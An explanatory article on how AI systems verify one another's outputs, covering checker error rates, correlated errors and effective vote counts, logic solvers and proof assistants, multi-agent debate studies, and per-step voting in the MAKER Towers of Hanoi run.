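# How AI systems check one another's answers for accuracy, and how logic-based checks are built into the process

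## What cross-checking is and what limits it

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. This procedure does not by itself check the text against the facts, so a model can produce a wrong date, a faulty step in a calculation or a citation to a nonexistent court case as fluently as a correct answer. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations. Cross-checking means using one or more AI systems to test the accuracy of another's output. It resembles auditing or peer review, but the checking model has often learned from much the same text as the model it checks, so it can make the same mistakes.

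*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) partly explains why one model might recognise a wrong answer when another could not find the right one. Some false claims are easy to spot because they break the rules of arithmetic or contradict the evidence they cite. Detecting others takes roughly as much expertise as getting the answer right, so a second model has no built-in advantage on those. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on the task and has to be measured.

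### The parts of a checking process

The generator is the model that writes the answer, draft or proof, and the checker judges what it wrote. The checker can be a different language model, another run of the same model, or an ordinary program without a language model. A validation checkpoint is a point where output must pass the check before anyone uses it.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) surveys the checks that developers apply to AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps. In some checks, the model examines its own work, for example by answering several times and keeping the majority answer. Others use an outside validator: another model tests the text claim by claim, a search engine looks up the facts, a computer runs the code, or a simulation tries out the plan. Developers also combine these methods. Lin and colleagues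 suggest light checkpoints at every stage of a long task, since an early error affects everything that follows.

When a checker rejects an answer, the generator can revise it, the system can withhold it, or a person can review it. Withholding is the simplest option but the least helpful to whoever asked. Revision lets the system return more answers, but it can fail, so Gutiérrez gives successful repair its own probability instead of assuming that every detected error gets fixed.

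### Four ways to use more than one model

The simplest form of cross-checking is a vote. Several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question without seeing each other's work, and a program counts the answers. Voting suits questions with short answers that either match or don't, but not essays, which are too varied to count this way.

In a debate, the models see each other's answers and argue about them over several rounds. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of the method, the earliest from 2023. They required a debate to have at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments. In most designs, every model reads every other model's full text, and a vote decides the final answer. The review found that researchers had mostly adopted this pattern by convention and had not compared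 it systematically with the alternatives. Reading each other's answers before voting can help the models correct an error, but it can also spread one.

In draft and review, one model writes and another criticises, so feedback goes only one way. Motger and colleagues do not count such one-way feedback as debate. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the verifier questions the generator about weak or unsupported parts of its reasoning and then ends the conversation with a verdict.

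In the remaining arrangement, a language model translates ordinary language into a formal language, and a symbolic checker then checks the translation. The checker is a program that applies exact rules and gives the same verdict every time. Systems that combine a neural network for the language with exact rules for the logic are called neuro-symbolic. Earlier systems such as Logic-LM and SatLM pass solver feedback back and forth while the model is still writing. *VeriTrans* (2026) instead runs the solver as a fixed step after the translation, which makes the step's speed and reliability easier to measure.

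### What gets through and what gets lost

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. The more common terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, while in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) it is a mistaken objection to a sound argument. Yield is the share of all items for which the process releases an answer.

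Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The checker stops 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones. It releases the other 875, of which 855 are right and 20 are wrong. The error rate is therefore 2.3% among released answers, compared with 10% for the generator alone. The yield, or share of answers released, is 87.5%.

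Of the 125 rejected answers, 45, or more than a third, were correct. This share grows as the generator improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same checker would catch 8 of them and reject about 50 correct ones, so only about one in seven rejected answers would be wrong.

If a second checker has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it catches 80% of the 20 wrong answers that remain and leaves 4. If it fails on exactly the same items as the first, all 20 remain. The table lists these cases alongside two pairs of error rates that *Checking the Checkers* collects for real checkers of mathematical answers. One pair is for a language model that judged solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The other is for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions.

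| Checking, for 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Yield | Wrong share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker: catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Two such checkers, independent errors | 812 | 4 | 81.6% | 0.5% |
| Two such checkers, identical errors | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Language model on MATH-500: 33.6% false acceptances, 16.2% false alarms | 754 | 34 | 78.8% | 4.3% |
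| AceMath-7B-RM: 2.0% false acceptances, 39.2% false alarms | 547 | 2 | 54.9% | 0.4% |

The last two rows show how much two usable checkers can differ. AceMath-7B-RM would release very few errors, but it would withhold nearly half the answers. The two rows are not directly comparable, because their rates come from different test sets, and researchers created the wrong answers for AceMath-7B-RM by corrupting right ones.

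Checkers can be even stricter. *Veritas* (2026) examines checkers that AI systems wrote for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Nearly all the systems produced checkers that failed to accept more than half of the reference solutions, which the official tests accept. This was partly because some systems delivered no verdict, which counted as an error. The same checkers were mostly good at rejecting a candidate that did nothing, so testing them only on bad work would have missed the problem.

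The share of wrong answers a checker catches also depends on which model wrote them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checking models with 15 generators. In mathematics, one checker (Qwen2.5-72B) rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a small, weak generator and only 17% of those by a much stronger one. Weak generators contradict themselves, which is easy to see. A strong generator that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution. A team that upgrades its generator therefore has to measure its checker's catch rate again.

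Revision loops give the generator more chances to get a wrong answer past the checker, which the table does not show. Suppose the generator does not know the answer and produces a new wrong draft after each rejection. If the checker has an independent 20% chance of missing the error in each draft, the chance that one of three drafts passes is 49%. The system would then correctly report that the answer had passed its check, even though the answer was wrong.

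### When the checkers share their mistakes

The second checker in the example helped because it was independent. Gutiérrez expresses this in a formula. Suppose a share c of the wrong answers lies in a blind spot common to all the checkers, and each checker catches a share s of the rest. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, m checkers miss a share c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m of the errors. As m grows, the second term shrinks quickly but c stays the same. False alarms also accumulate. If each checker wrongly rejects a share r of the right answers, together they reject a share 1 − (1 − r)^m.

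Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong answers lie in a blind spot common to all the checkers, and that each checker catches 80 of the other 90, so that its overall rate is still 80%. Two checkers leave about 11 errors, and ten leave 10. But ten checkers with a 5% false-alarm rate each would reject 40% of the right answers. The share of wrong answers among those that pass is lowest with three checkers, at about 1.3%, and rises to 1.8% with ten. After the third, each extra checker of this kind costs money and slightly increases that share. Shrinking the blind spot does help, and for that Gutiérrez recommends a different kind of evidence, from other tools or data, human expertise or formal checks.

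Voting runs into the same limit, and there a standard formula from survey statistics gives its size. If n voters make errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 when one voter's errors tell nothing about another's, 1 when they always err together), their effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from the variance of their average, a measure of how much it scatters. If each vote is right with probability p, a single vote has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of votes multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the correlated votes' average.

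With eight voters and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent voters is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. With eight hundred voters, it is just under 2. Adding voters can never raise it above 1/ρ.

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the five models that sorted software packages had a correlation of about 0.52, so 0.5 is not a pessimistic guess. Agreement among models this correlated is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that when nine models from seven families judged unanimously how two sentences relate, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases.

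The formula should use the correlation between the checkers' errors, not between their verdicts. Two excellent checkers almost always agree because both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so their verdicts would be highly correlated even if their errors were unrelated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items.

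The formula also describes the average of the votes, while most systems act on the majority. McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, points out that averaging more independent inputs makes the average more precise, whereas taking their majority turns a small lean into a more decisive result. Suppose nine voters are each right 80% of the time. On a random half of the questions they all copy one voter, and on the other half they vote independently. The majority is right 89% of the time, because it is almost always right on the independent half, even though the correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is only 1.8. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) accordingly treats the accuracy that the formula predicts as a cautious lower bound, and reports real votes that were more accurate. The effective number is useful for showing that a group has fewer independent votes than members, but it is a poor substitute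 for measuring how often the majority is right.

### What a logic solver and a proof assistant decide

Symbolic checkers offer evidence of a different kind, since they do not share a language model's habits. Two types matter in practice.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. SMT-LIB, the initiative behind the common input language for these solvers, defines the task as checking whether formulas are satisfiable with respect to some background theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers. According to *Basic Commands*, Microsoft's guide to the solver Z3, the solver returns "sat" if the statements can all be true, "unsat" if they cannot, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which. After "sat", it can also produce an example that makes all the statements true.

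To test whether a conclusion follows from some rules, the user gives the solver the rules and the negation of the conclusion. Suppose a delivery firm requires a signature for every parcel over 20 kg, and a chatbot has told a customer that their 25 kg parcel needs one. The solver receives the rule, the weight and the statement "this parcel does not need a signature". These cannot all be true, so the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the chatbot's answer follows from the rule and the weight. Without the weight, the solver would have found a case consistent with both the rule and the statement, such as a 15 kg parcel, and the answer would not have followed. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* gives the general principle that a formula always holds exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

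A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. In Lean, a proof assistant for mathematics and software, a small core program called the kernel does this checking, and according to the manual it "does nothing other than check proof terms". Larger and more convenient tools help to construct the proof, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in them cannot make a false proof pass. Rocq Prover's *Core language* documents the same design in another proof assistant. An SMT solver searches for the answer itself and sometimes stops without finding one. A proof assistant can handle far more of mathematics, but it has to be given a proof, and if that proof fails, the statement may still be true.

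Solvers and proof checkers check only the formal text they receive. If the translating model had turned "over 20 kg" into "at least 20 kg", the solver would give the wrong verdict on a parcel of exactly 20 kg on every run. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests for such errors by translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then using a solver to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error somewhere in the chain, but two equivalent versions can still differ from the original rule. No exact procedure exists for comparing an English sentence with its meaning in logic, so a person or another fallible model must make that comparison. Proofs have the same limit. According to Lean's manual, the program can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not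 whether it is the intended statement".

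## Copies of one model that debate and revise their answers

Multi-agent debate uses no exact rules. In its simplest form, the debaters are copies of one language model, and together they often do better than a single copy. Much of the research since 2023 has tried to find out whether the improvement comes from the copies correcting each other or from the vote at the end.

### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol that later studies have mostly followed. Each copy, or agent, has its own conversation. The agents' first answers differ only because a language model chooses each word partly at random.

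In one example, two agents debate a puzzle about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, the agents answer alone. One gets 595, while the other sets up the wrong equation, tries out some numbers and gets 225. A program then copies each answer, with its reasoning, into the other agent's conversation and asks for an updated response. In the second round, the mistaken agent corrects its count of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. In the third, it reads the other agent's solution again, agrees with it and answers 595 without doing any new calculation. With more agents, each one reads all the others' answers, and the most common answer after the last round becomes the final answer.

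Du and colleagues had three ChatGPT agents debate for two rounds. The agents solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for one agent, 72.1% for one agent that criticised its own answer, and 69.0% for a vote without discussion. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%. Each score has a margin of nearly 4 points, so the difference could be chance. Debate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.9% to 71.1%, but the paper gives no voting result for that exam.

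Some of these debates reached the right answer even though every agent's first answer was wrong. A vote on the first answers could not have done this. The agents also tended to agree with one another readily, and prompts that made them hold on to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Separating the vote from the discussion

A debate that ends in a vote combines discussion with voting, and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the two separately in *Debate or Vote*. They put questions from seven benchmarks to five copies of a small model and counted the votes before any discussion. They then ran debates of two, three and five rounds in three arrangements, which differed in which other copies' answers each copy read. For each model, the table gives the result from the best of the nine debate settings, a choice that favours debate.

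| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best debate setting | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead over debate comes entirely from one benchmark of 100 arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote leads by about 2 points even when arithmetic is excluded. The evidence that debate lowers accuracy is therefore weaker than the table suggests, but debate improved on the vote little or not at all.

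Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open models. In debate, three agents wrote nine answers over three rounds, while voting used nine independent answers. On four automatically scored benchmarks, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate processed 3.4 times as much text as voting because the agents reread each other's answers in every round.

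Scoring problems can be as large as the differences between debate and voting that researchers are trying to measure. How a program finds the final answer in a long response may partly explain why Du and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate. Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K in two ways. With the original extraction method, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Measurement errors can also hurt debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had exceeded, without warning, the amount of text some models could read, and fixing this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting into a tie.

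### Why talking need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also have a mathematical explanation that treats an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds three green balls for the right answer and two red ones for a wrong answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball, reports its colour and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Three agents start with identical urns. After each round, every agent adds three balls to its own urn, matching the colours that all three agents reported.

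| Right answers in the first round | Chance | Each urn afterwards | Chance that an agent's next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 green, 2 red | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 green, 3 red | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 green, 4 red | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 green, 5 red | 37.5% |

The average of the last column, weighted by each row's probability, is 60%, which is where the agents began. Groups with a good first round improve and groups with a bad one get worse, and these effects cancel out. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

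Voting afterwards does little to change this. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 64.2% of the time. But the agents agree more often after the exchange, and the chance that all three give the wrong answer rises from 6.4% to 7.8%.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail if the agents are different models or if each reads only its neighbours. The proof also assumes that an agent gives every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it.

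This second assumption matters more, because debate relies on good arguments persuading more than bad ones. Suppose each right answer came with an argument convincing enough to add two green balls, while a wrong answer still added one red ball. Expected accuracy would then rise from 60% to 66% in one round. If the wrong answers were more convincing, it would fall to 53%. The theorem does not show which of these happens in a real debate.

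Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stays essentially flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, and this holds for most of their benchmarks. But for Qwen, accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, and accuracy on arithmetic was 54% in the first round they list, compared with 81% for a single agent. Something worse than neutral drift seems to have affected those debates.

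When agents were not allowed to change a correct answer, Qwen's average rose to about 83%, well above voting without debate. This rule requires knowing the right answer, so the result only shows how much a perfect safeguard could gain. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, improved on ordinary debate but reached only 76.3%, slightly below voting.

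### What agreement is worth after a debate

An agent that reads its peers' answers gets both new information and another chance to think. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects with a control called reflection, in which agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier answers.

The researchers assembled 2,400 questions. A third covered knowledge and reasoning, a third covered values and moral judgment, and a third covered safety and when to refuse a request. Reference answers existed for 1,700 of the questions. In each debate, three copies of one model answered independently and then debated for three rounds. The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small and open.

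Compared with a vote on the three agents' first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points on both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma. The gain on Llama was 0.5 points, which could be chance. These figures cover only non-numeric questions that had a reference answer and for which a program could read every agent's response. Including questions with unreadable responses inflates the gain to about three points, because unreadable first answers count against the vote. Each agent also wrote three more answers during the debate, which the vote did not use.

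Unanimous errors grew more than accuracy did. All three Qwen agents agreed on a wrong answer for 6.6% of questions after reflection and 9.8% after debate. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.2% on Llama and by 3.6 points on Gemma. On Qwen, the final answer after debate was wrong for 10.8% of questions, so all three agents agreed on about nine in ten of the wrong answers. A validation checkpoint that sent answers to a person only when the agents disagreed would have missed these errors.

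Batra and colleagues also calculated the effective number of votes. After three rounds of debate, three agents were worth 1.07 votes on every model, compared with 1.27 to 1.62 after reflection. In a longer run of twelve rounds, limited to questions where the agents had disagreed at first, debating groups ended at 1.02 to 1.07 votes and reflecting groups at 1.70 to 2.10. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. AI reviewers that read one another's reviews also risk converging. A process that uses disagreement as a warning sign should record the agents' answers before they see each other's.

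When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was nearly the same whether the group's final answer was right or wrong, which is roughly consistent with the urn model.

Another experiment tested when an agent changes its answer. In cases where an agent had revised its answer, the researchers stopped it just after it had read its peers' responses and made it choose an option before writing any reasoning. On Qwen, this immediate choice matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% for revisions made during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. In many debate turns, the written reasoning seems to justify a choice the model had already made, so the argument in the transcript may not have caused the change.

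The agents still responded to more than the vote count. When the researchers showed Qwen only its peers' reasoning, without their final answers, its preference shifted about twice as far as when it saw only the answers. In all three models, a peer's stated track record also had more influence than whether the prompt called the peer a professor or an ordinary member of the public.

### When debate helps and when it hurts

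In some experiments, debate made the answers worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some identical and some mixed. They compared each group's vote before and after debate on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, but one group with a Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28% on MMLU. Agents that changed their minds went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce the harmful changes.

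Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite, with more corrections than corruptions. Their models were mostly newer, which may be part of the reason. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the independent answers to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed level through the fifth round. Stopping after the first exchange would avoid most of the computation in a long debate. Giving the agents different personalities generally lowered accuracy.

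The largest gains come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents puzzles in which each player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents had to work out every player's role from the players' statements. They discussed one player at a time, revised their answers, and then voted on each role. On puzzles with four players, the share of fully correct group solutions rose from 17.3% before debate to 69.3% afterwards. With eight players, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

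These numbers overstate what discussion alone achieved. The study had no control in which agents put in the same effort working alone, and a stronger model, GPT-5, could break ties. The initial vote was also an unusually weak baseline. On the four-player puzzles, the average agent solved 35.3% alone, twice the rate of the initial vote, because voting role by role can combine parts of different solutions into a wrong one. Even so, the average agent's accuracy rose to 77.1% after debate.

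Debate probably suits these puzzles because an agent can test a proposed role against the statements and find a contradiction. This gives a correct argument an advantage it lacks on questions of everyday knowledge, where an agent can only compare its own impression with its peers'. Stronger models also did better when most of the group was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. Final answers also tended to be more accurate on puzzles where the agents had no clear majority at the start, after adjusting for difficulty and the agents' initial accuracy.

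Such results suggest debating only some questions, but it is difficult to choose which ones. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports only a slight average advantage for debate over voting, because debate does better on many questions and worse on many others, and these differences largely cancel out. A system that could predict where debate would do better would be much more accurate than either method. However, the signals available before a debate were better at identifying questions where it would do no harm than questions where it would help.

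### Protecting a correct minority

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when only the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with three different models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 1,754 questions, 686 ended in a two-to-one split after debate, and the dissenter was right in 175 of those, about a quarter. Siding with the dissenter in exactly those 175 cases would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, but doing so in every split would lower it.

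He and colleagues trained a small conventional classifier to decide when to overturn the majority. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position and how much support each side's reasoning received. The classifier corrected 39 wrong majority answers and overturned 9 right ones, a net gain of 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same debates and chose a side, it corrected 70 answers but overturned 94 right ones, a net loss of 1.37 points. Using a stronger language model as judge therefore does not always improve accuracy. He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters.

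The classifier needs past debates with known answers, and the researchers tuned its caution setting separately for each benchmark, in one case with only 33 split votes. With one setting for all benchmarks, the gain shrinks to 1.08 points. The classifier also relies on GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning for eight of its 22 features, although removing them loses only about 0.3 points.

Other methods change the debate before the final vote. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) passes on only the responses that disagree most, so that repeated majority answers do not outweigh the others. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates extra first answers and starts the debate with the most varied selection. This makes it more likely that the right answer is among them, but it discards how often each answer came up, which is the information a vote relies on. The paper's proof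 that variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed as those with fewer.

Zhu and colleagues also train agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider their peers' confidence. In the urn model, a more confident answer would add more balls, so the debate would drift towards the truth if confident agents tend to be right and away from it if they tend to be wrong. Because language models tend to be overconfident, the training rewards high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. The researchers report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. This is probably the most direct answer to the martingale argument, but it requires a model that its users can retrain.

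### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, partly for practical reasons. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a leading model already answers nearly everything on the usual benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. For some of their experiments, Batra and colleagues also needed access to the models' internal workings, which companies do not give for their best systems.

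The few tests on larger or more capable models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, Choi and colleagues measured 94.3% for voting and 94.0% for the best debate on GSM8K. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored within 1.6 points of each other on four benchmarks. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on questions about legal contracts, where one agent scored 83.4% and the best three-agent debate scored 80.6%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

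Those models' behaviour is hard to predict. The logic puzzles suggest that a more capable agent is better at resisting a wrong majority, which would favour debate. But *Variation in Verification* found that a more capable agent's mistakes are also harder to catch. If all the debaters are copies of one strong model, each has to find the flaw in an argument that it could have written. Testing which effect is larger would require problems that the strongest models still often get wrong, and a comparison between debate and a vote over the same number of answers.

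## Voting on every step of a million-step task

In most of the debate experiments, voting without discussion did about as well as voting after it. MAKER, a system that Cognizant's AI Lab built with the University of Texas at Austin, uses no discussion and takes a separate vote on every step of a long task. In November 2025, it solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

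The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the smallest on top. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks that MAKER had to move. Each move starts from the position the previous one left, so one mistake can ruin everything after it. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves without an error, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

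### One call for each move

MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that involves a different disk. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which go into the prompt for the next call.

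No call sees the reasoning from earlier calls, which removes one source of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from studies of coding, tool use and controlled reasoning tasks that models make more errors after they have already made one. Short calls also make voting practical, because the computation needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. If each call produced 100 moves, two replies would agree only if all 100 matched.

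### The ahead-by-k vote

For each move, MAKER samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three identical replies are enough. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs two more votes to win four to one.

The chance that the right answer wins follows from a short argument. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the total chances of a right and a wrong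 result are in the same proportion. The vote is certain to end eventually, so the two chances add up to 1, and the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The table applies this formula to the whole puzzle for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
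|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 takes a third more votes and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Each time k rises by one, the expected number of errors falls by a factor of about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

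All of this assumes that every step has the same p and that the votes are independent. Repeated samples from one model often share errors, so independence needs testing.

### Discarding suspicious replies

Before counting a vote, MAKER checks the reply for signs that it is unreliable. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format, and samples again. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

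In one overlong reply, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 lay on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It rechecked the position repeatedly, chose an illegal move, and ran out of space while writing down the result.

An earlier version of the program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. With repair and a high length limit, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted or overly long replies removed some of these shared errors. Shared errors matter more than the average error rate because two matching wrong votes can start a wrong majority.

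The format check also requires each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, so a reply that loses or duplicates a disk never reaches the vote. The program does not check whether the move is legal, although this would have taken only a few more lines of code.

### The million-move run

The researchers first estimated each candidate model's error rate on a random sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, k = 2 would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and k = 3 would give a 99.9% chance. They wanted a chance of at least 95%, so they chose k = 3.

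A run with k = 3 needs at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The few moves that needed extra votes added almost nothing to the cost. OpenAI's o3-mini made slightly fewer errors per move, but it and the other commercial candidates would have cost thousands of dollars more. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

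A few moves took more than five votes, and move 10,241 took 18. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In two of the published replies, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when disk 2 was on top, and proposed moving disk 13 onto that peg. The two replies gave different resulting positions for this illegal move, so the program counted them as different answers, which may have helped the right answer win. When the researchers later sampled more replies, the right answer continued to pull ahead.

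The test before the run could not have ruled out moves on which the model consistently prefers a wrong answer. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But a sample of that size can easily miss a problem that affects up to about 3 moves in 10,000, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle. Even one such move would probably make the run fail.

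### Steps where the wrong answer is more likely

If p is 0.4 on such a step and the wrong replies all agree, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3 and only a 2% chance with k = 10. Extra votes therefore make the mistake more likely. One step like this limits the success rate of the whole task, however accurate the model is on the other steps.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of cells holds n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers supplied the strategy and asked for one move per call, as in MAKER. They compared single replies, a vote with k = 3, and their own method, LEAD.

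| Model and puzzle | One reply per move | Vote on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 (143 moves) | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 (168 moves) | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 (195 moves) | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 13 (195 moves) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 (224 moves) | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 (255 moves) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 (288 moves) | 4% | 96% | 100% |

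With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzles with 14 and 16 checkers of each colour but failed on most or all attempts with 13 and 15. Length alone cannot explain this pattern. Most moves had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any move, so voting could correct the errors.

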